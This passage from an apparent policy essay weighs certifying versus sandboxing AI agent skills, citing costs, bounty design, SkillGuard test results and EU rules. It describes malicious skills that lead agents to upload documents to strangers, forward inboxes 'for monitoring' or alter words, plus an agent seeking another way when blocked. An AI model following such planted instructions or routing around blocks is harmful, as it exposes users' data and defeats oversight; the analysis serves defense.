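If a certifier rechecks 20% of evaluations and a laboratory can save $4,000 by fabricating one, the penalty must exceed $20,000 to make fabrication unprofitable. Certifiers who fear liability could refuse complicated tools or charge more than small publishers can afford.

Bounties would pay anyone who showed that a labeled tool could behave contrary to its label. The finder doesn't depend on the publisher for future work, so they have no reason to be lenient. But a dishonest publisher could plant a flaw and split the reward with a friend who reports it. Paying the reward from the publisher's own deposit would remove the profit from this scheme. A deposit would also support premise 3, because honest publishers would eventually get their money back and thieves would risk losing theirs. However, a hobbyist can afford only a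 small deposit, and a criminal might offer much more for a working attack.

Certifiers are reluctant to withdraw a laboratory's accreditation, the most severe penalty, because doing so could cast doubt on every certificate based on the laboratory's work and leave publishers with fewer laboratories to choose from. Gujarat's regulator could already withdraw accreditation before the trial, yet false reports were common. A milder penalty might deter more cheating because certifiers could apply it routinely. A laboratory that missed too many planted backdoors could receive fewer tools in the next random draw and lose its accreditation only if it didn't improve.

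## Whether certification could keep up, and what could replace it

Random assignment and repeat checks would make labels more trustworthy, but they would also make each evaluation more expensive, and there are already far more skills than laboratories could examine. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.4 million skills were available in June 2026. The Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products List* contained 1,794 current products and 4,519 archived ones in July 2025, about 25 years after the scheme began.

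### The bill for 1% of all skills

Recent prices for a Common Criteria evaluation are hard to find. Janovsky and colleagues say an evaluation takes "months or even years" and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Patel gives similar figures in 2026 but cites Janovsky and colleagues for them, so this isn't independent confirmation.

*Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, lists an EAL2 evaluation at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and an EAL4 evaluation at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years. These prices are probably old, because the undated slides give the number of countries that recognize Common Criteria as 26, and there were 36 in August 2025.

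For aviation software, Black Duck's *Coverity Risk Mitigation for DO-178C* (September 2025) estimates a cost of $25 to $100 per line of code. The paper gives no source for this estimate, and Black Duck sells a tool meant to reduce the cost. An older edition from Synopsys, under the same title, gives the same range, so the estimate predates 2025.

One percent of 1.4 million is 14,000 skills. The table shows the cost of examining them once, and the cost if publishers updated each skill monthly and every update needed a full examination. The DO-178C row assumes 200 lines of script per skill. The last row allows 30 minutes per skill, the most that the two reviewers in the vulnerability survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues spent.

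| Examination | All 14,000 skills, once | With monthly updates |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, EAL4 | $4.2 billion to $10.5 billion | $50 billion to $126 billion a year |
| Common Criteria, EAL2 | $1.4 billion to $2.4 billion | $17 billion to $29 billion a year |
| DO-178C | $70 million to $280 million | $840 million to $3.4 billion a year |
| Expert reading | 7,000 hours | 84,000 hours a year |

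The Common Criteria figures are surely too high for skills, because a laboratory can evaluate a few pages of instructions and a short script much faster than a firewall. The DO-178C figures are closer in scale but leave out the English instructions. Expert reading looks feasible, since four people could do 7,000 hours of it in a year and about 48 people could keep up with the monthly updates. A large marketplace could therefore offer Tier 2, an independent reading, for its most important skills, but it couldn't offer anything like a traditional evaluation.

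Delay is as much of a problem as money. If an EAL4 evaluation took one to two years, a skill updated monthly would be 12 to 24 versions past the one evaluated when the certificate arrived. In its *Canadian Common Criteria Program Instructions*, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security expects laboratories to finish within six months of a product's listing as "in evaluation". Even on that schedule, the certificate would be about six versions behind.

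GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), an audit of the American scheme for Congress, shows that these delays are an old complaint. Vendors needed about six months to prepare their documents before testing could start. Ten of 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products said the products on the approved list weren't the most current versions.

The American scheme also struggled to find people to review the laboratories' work, and a new reviewer took 12 to 24 months to train. About five to seven products entered evaluation each month. At seven a month, it would take more than 160 years for 14,000 skills to enter evaluation.

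According to the audit, officials said that evaluators found flaws in nearly every product and that an average evaluation led to two or three fixes. Even at the EAL2 prices above, that works out to roughly $33,000 to $85,000 per fix, although buyers also got better documentation and some vendors improved how they developed software. Nobody had collected the data to check the officials' figure for fixes, because laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with vendors.

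Patel suggests two ways to certify software that changes constantly. A certifier could approve the process that produces each version and examine only a sample of them, or certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. Patel thinks neither is ready for use. Sampling would be particularly risky on a skill marketplace, since a malicious publisher needs only one unexamined update. A stable core is more promising if the core is the runtime, which the publisher doesn't control.

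### Three ways to reduce the bill

The simplest reply to these calculations is that few skills need a high tier. Pan and colleagues read 1,260 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP, half chosen for popularity and half at random. In 476 of them (38%), they found no explicit instruction to act on a file, website or other resource. Many of these 476 skills probably need no more than isolation.

However, about 10% of the skills called an outside service, such as a cloud storage provider. If that rate held for all 1.4 million skills, 140,000 would call one, ten times the number in the table. Few skills on ClawHub had a star or a comment, so most of these 140,000 may have hardly any users. A marketplace could therefore start with skills that are both popular and dangerous. It would have to monitor the others, since attackers can add malicious code after a skill becomes popular.

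Automation can also reduce the work of checking updates. The scanners on ClawHub disagree too much to replace a human reader, but a computer can easily repeat attacks that an evaluator has already designed. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, an unprotected agent averaged 190 to 338 seconds per run. At that speed, one machine could repeat the 400 attacks on Pay Invoices in 21 to 38 hours, and 40 machines could do it in under an hour. People would still need to design new attacks, especially for new features.

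Machine-written proofs could reduce the work required for the top tier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. By comparison, people spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating system kernel.

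The two projects proved different kinds of things. The seL4 proofs establish that the kernel does what its specification says, down to the binary code that the processor runs. Common Criteria doesn't require proof down to the binary even at EAL7, where the mathematical proof can stop at the design and an informal comparison connects the design to the code. One of Anthropic's results is much narrower. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The cost did drop, but comparing 123 libraries with one kernel exaggerates how much.

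Even if proofs become easier to produce, they won't cover a skill's written instructions. Software can check a proof about a program because the programming language gives every statement an exact meaning, which an instruction like "Ask the user if an invoice looks unusual" lacks. A developer could translate it into a rule, such as asking whenever an invoice is more than 50% above the supplier's average, and prove that `match.py` detects every such invoice. But the proof would cover only the developer's rule, and the model might still act on a different interpretation of the English.

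### Confining tools instead of certifying them

The main alternative to certification is to treat every tool as untrusted and limit what it can do. The runtime gives each tool narrow permissions, runs it in a sandbox and requires human approval before an irreversible action. These controls can be applied to a newly published tool before anyone has evaluated it.

SkillGuard, the system that Pan and colleagues built, works this way. For each capability a skill needs, its manifest specifies whether the runtime should allow it, ask the user or refuse, and it can add limits, such as access to one folder only. Whenever the agent is about to use a tool, SkillGuard does the following:

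1. It translates the tool's name into a standard capability, such as reading a file or sending data to a website.
2. It compares the capability and its details with the manifest and with anything the user has already approved.
3. If the manifest requires confirmation, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session or refuse it. An approval for the session keeps the manifest's limits.
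4. If the action is a shell command, a separate read-only agent also reads the command and any script it refers to, and lists what they would do. SkillGuard checks that list in the same way and blocks the command if the analysis fails.

For example, one skill in the tests edits Word documents. The malicious version's instructions include a backup step whose script uploads the document to a stranger. SkillGuard reads the script, finds that it needs to send data over the network, and blocks it because the manifest doesn't declare that capability.

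Step 4 depends on an agent correctly predicting what a script will do, and an attacker could try to write a script that misleads the agent. A container without network access would be more reliable for this skill, because it blocks the upload however the script is written.

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 skills with three coding agents, each using one of its maker's smaller models. Every skill had two malicious versions, one with a disguised instruction and one with an obvious instruction. The table shows results without SkillGuard, then with it:

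| Agent | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard stopped roughly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which is useful but far from enough for a skill that handles money. The choice of agent mattered more. Claude Code without SkillGuard resisted more attacks than Gemini CLI with it, partly because Claude Code often refused or asked for confirmation, and partly because it failed at many complex tasks, including those the attacks required.

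Codex CLI gained the most protection but also completed a fifth fewer legitimate tasks. A company whose agent failed at 22% of its tasks instead of 2% would probably turn SkillGuard off, though Pan and colleagues call the decrease slight. They suggest that the manifests may have omitted some capabilities the tasks needed.

SkillGuard also used 24.7% more tokens on average. With it, Claude Code finished 43% sooner because it tended to stop when SkillGuard blocked something, while Codex CLI looked for another way and took 92% longer.

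Pan and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the protection SkillGuard offers, because their experiment automatically approved every request that the manifest declared, whereas a real user might refuse a suspicious one. An attentive user might, but Metere argues that people who receive many requests tend to approve them all.

The manifests also favored SkillGuard, because two of the researchers wrote them by studying the clean version of each skill, before the attack was added. A malicious publisher would write both the skill and its manifest, and could declare the network access that the theft required. The experiment is therefore better evidence about attackers who tamper with a clean skill than about publishers who are dishonest from the start.

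### When the tool needs the dangerous permission

Many of the attacks that got past SkillGuard used permissions that the skill legitimately needed. In one, an email skill instructed the agent to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". An email skill needs permission to send email, so SkillGuard had no grounds for blocking the forwarding. In another, a document skill replaced politically sensitive words in the user's text, which required only the read and write access that any edit needs.

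Pan and colleagues propose narrower permissions, such as a list of websites that a skill may contact. This would stop a skill from uploading the user's inbox directly to a stranger's server, but not from forwarding it through the user's own email service, which would have to be on the list. A limit on recipients would work better. The runtime could allow replies to people who have written to the user and require the user's approval before sending to any other address.

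SkillGuard's vocabulary would be too coarse for Pay Invoices, because none of its 21 types of protected resource is a payment. SkillGuard could classify both paying a supplier and sending the supplier's prices to a competitor as calls to an outside service. The `pay` capability in Metere's vocabulary distinguishes the two, but it can't establish whether the user owes the money.

A runtime can also make some irreversible actions reversible by delaying them. It could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes and payments until the next morning, so that the user can cancel them. Most invoices can wait a day, but an order to sell shares often can't. The delay also doesn't help if nobody checks the waiting payments.

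For the document skill, the runtime could save the earlier version and show the user every change. This works for a two-page letter, but in a 300-page contract with thousands of small formatting changes, the user could easily overlook one altered word. Some evidence about the skill itself would then be worth obtaining.

### Dividing the work between confinement and tiers

Confinement is often easiest where certification is hardest, and vice versa. One setting can block a list-sorting skill from the network, but proving that the skill will never try to use the network takes an evaluator. For a payment skill, no setting can separate a correct invoice from a false one, but an evaluator can test how the skill handles duplicate bills and changed bank details.

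| Skill | What the runtime would enforce | What an evaluator would still examine |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts lists | No network; access to one file | Nothing, unless the result matters |
| Edits documents | Saved versions; a record of every change | Whether it makes edits that nobody requested |
| Sends email | Known recipients only; a ten-minute delay | Whether text in a message can make it forward other messages |
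| Pays invoices | Listed suppliers; a daily limit; an overnight delay | Duplicate bills, false bank details and hidden instructions |

This division depends on the runtime, which would need the most rigorous examination, as the partitioning mechanism does on an aircraft. Only several dozen products load skills, and at the EAL4 prices above, examining 40 runtimes would cost $12 million to $30 million, compared with at least $4.2 billion for 14,000 skills. Runtimes also change often, so the stable core that Patel proposes could be the small part that enforces permissions. Machine-written proofs would be especially useful there, because a proof that no payment can bypass the limit would hold for every skill and every model.

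Patel also recommends that certified products have a command that reports whether they are still in the evaluated configuration. A runtime could run such a check before each payment to see whether the skill's files, the model and the other installed tools still matched the label. If they didn't, the runtime could go back to asking the user to approve each payment. A skill's publisher could then release an update immediately, and users could install it without choosing between a security fix and a valid certificate. They would lose only automatic payments, and only until an evaluator had examined the new version.

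### Who could require a label

Europe has the most developed legal basis for certifying software, but its main rules are older than skills. The Cyber Resilience Act will impose security obligations, from design to vulnerability handling, on manufacturers and software vendors that sell connected products in the EU. Mondaq's *EUCC* (2025) states that the Act starts to apply in 2027 and describes the EUCC, Europe's Common Criteria scheme, as a step toward compliance.

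The Act and the EUCC predate the skill format, so neither has rules written specifically for skills. General software rules could still apply to some of them. The law may treat a company that sells a skill with scripts differently from a hobbyist who gives away a page of English instructions, because the company is much more like a software vendor.

The EU is also revising the Cybersecurity Act, under which it creates certification schemes. The European Commission has proposed replacing the 2019 Act with one that also covers the security of technology supply chains, according to its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026). Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps* reports that the Commission made the proposal on January 20, 2026, and that it went to the European Parliament's industry committee.

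The proposal would give ENISA 12 months to develop a candidate scheme, according to Conventus Law. That would be a big improvement on the EUCC, which took four and a half years from the Commission's request to adoption. Conventus Law lists cloud services, 5G, managed security services and the security of whole organizations among the areas the wider framework affects. Agent tools aren't on that list, so someone would first have to persuade the Commission to request a scheme for them.

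The employers' federation BusinessEurope insists in its position paper *Cybersecurity Act II* (2026) that certification must remain "strictly voluntary" and warns that pressure from public institutions could make it compulsory in practice. It also wants certified companies to be exempt from further national checks, which would give publishers a reason to apply even if certification stayed voluntary.

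American experience shows how strongly a large buyer can influence a market. From July 2002, federal policy required evaluated security products for systems that handle classified information or intelligence work. GAO reported that the American scheme had about 20 evaluated products in January 2002 and 127 by February 2006, with another 142 in evaluation. A government or a large bank could bar its agents from loading payment tools that lack a label. Such a buyer couldn't adopt either of the industry drafts described earlier as it stands, because OSSASAI and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* grade agents and their deployments, not individual skills.

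The companies that make runtimes could act soonest. They already decide which permissions a tool gets, so they could require a recognized label before letting a tool make payments unattended, without waiting for a law. But some of them also publish their own tools, and would have a commercial reason to grade competitors' tools more strictly. It would be fairer for the company to write the permission rules but have no say in which evaluator examines each tool.
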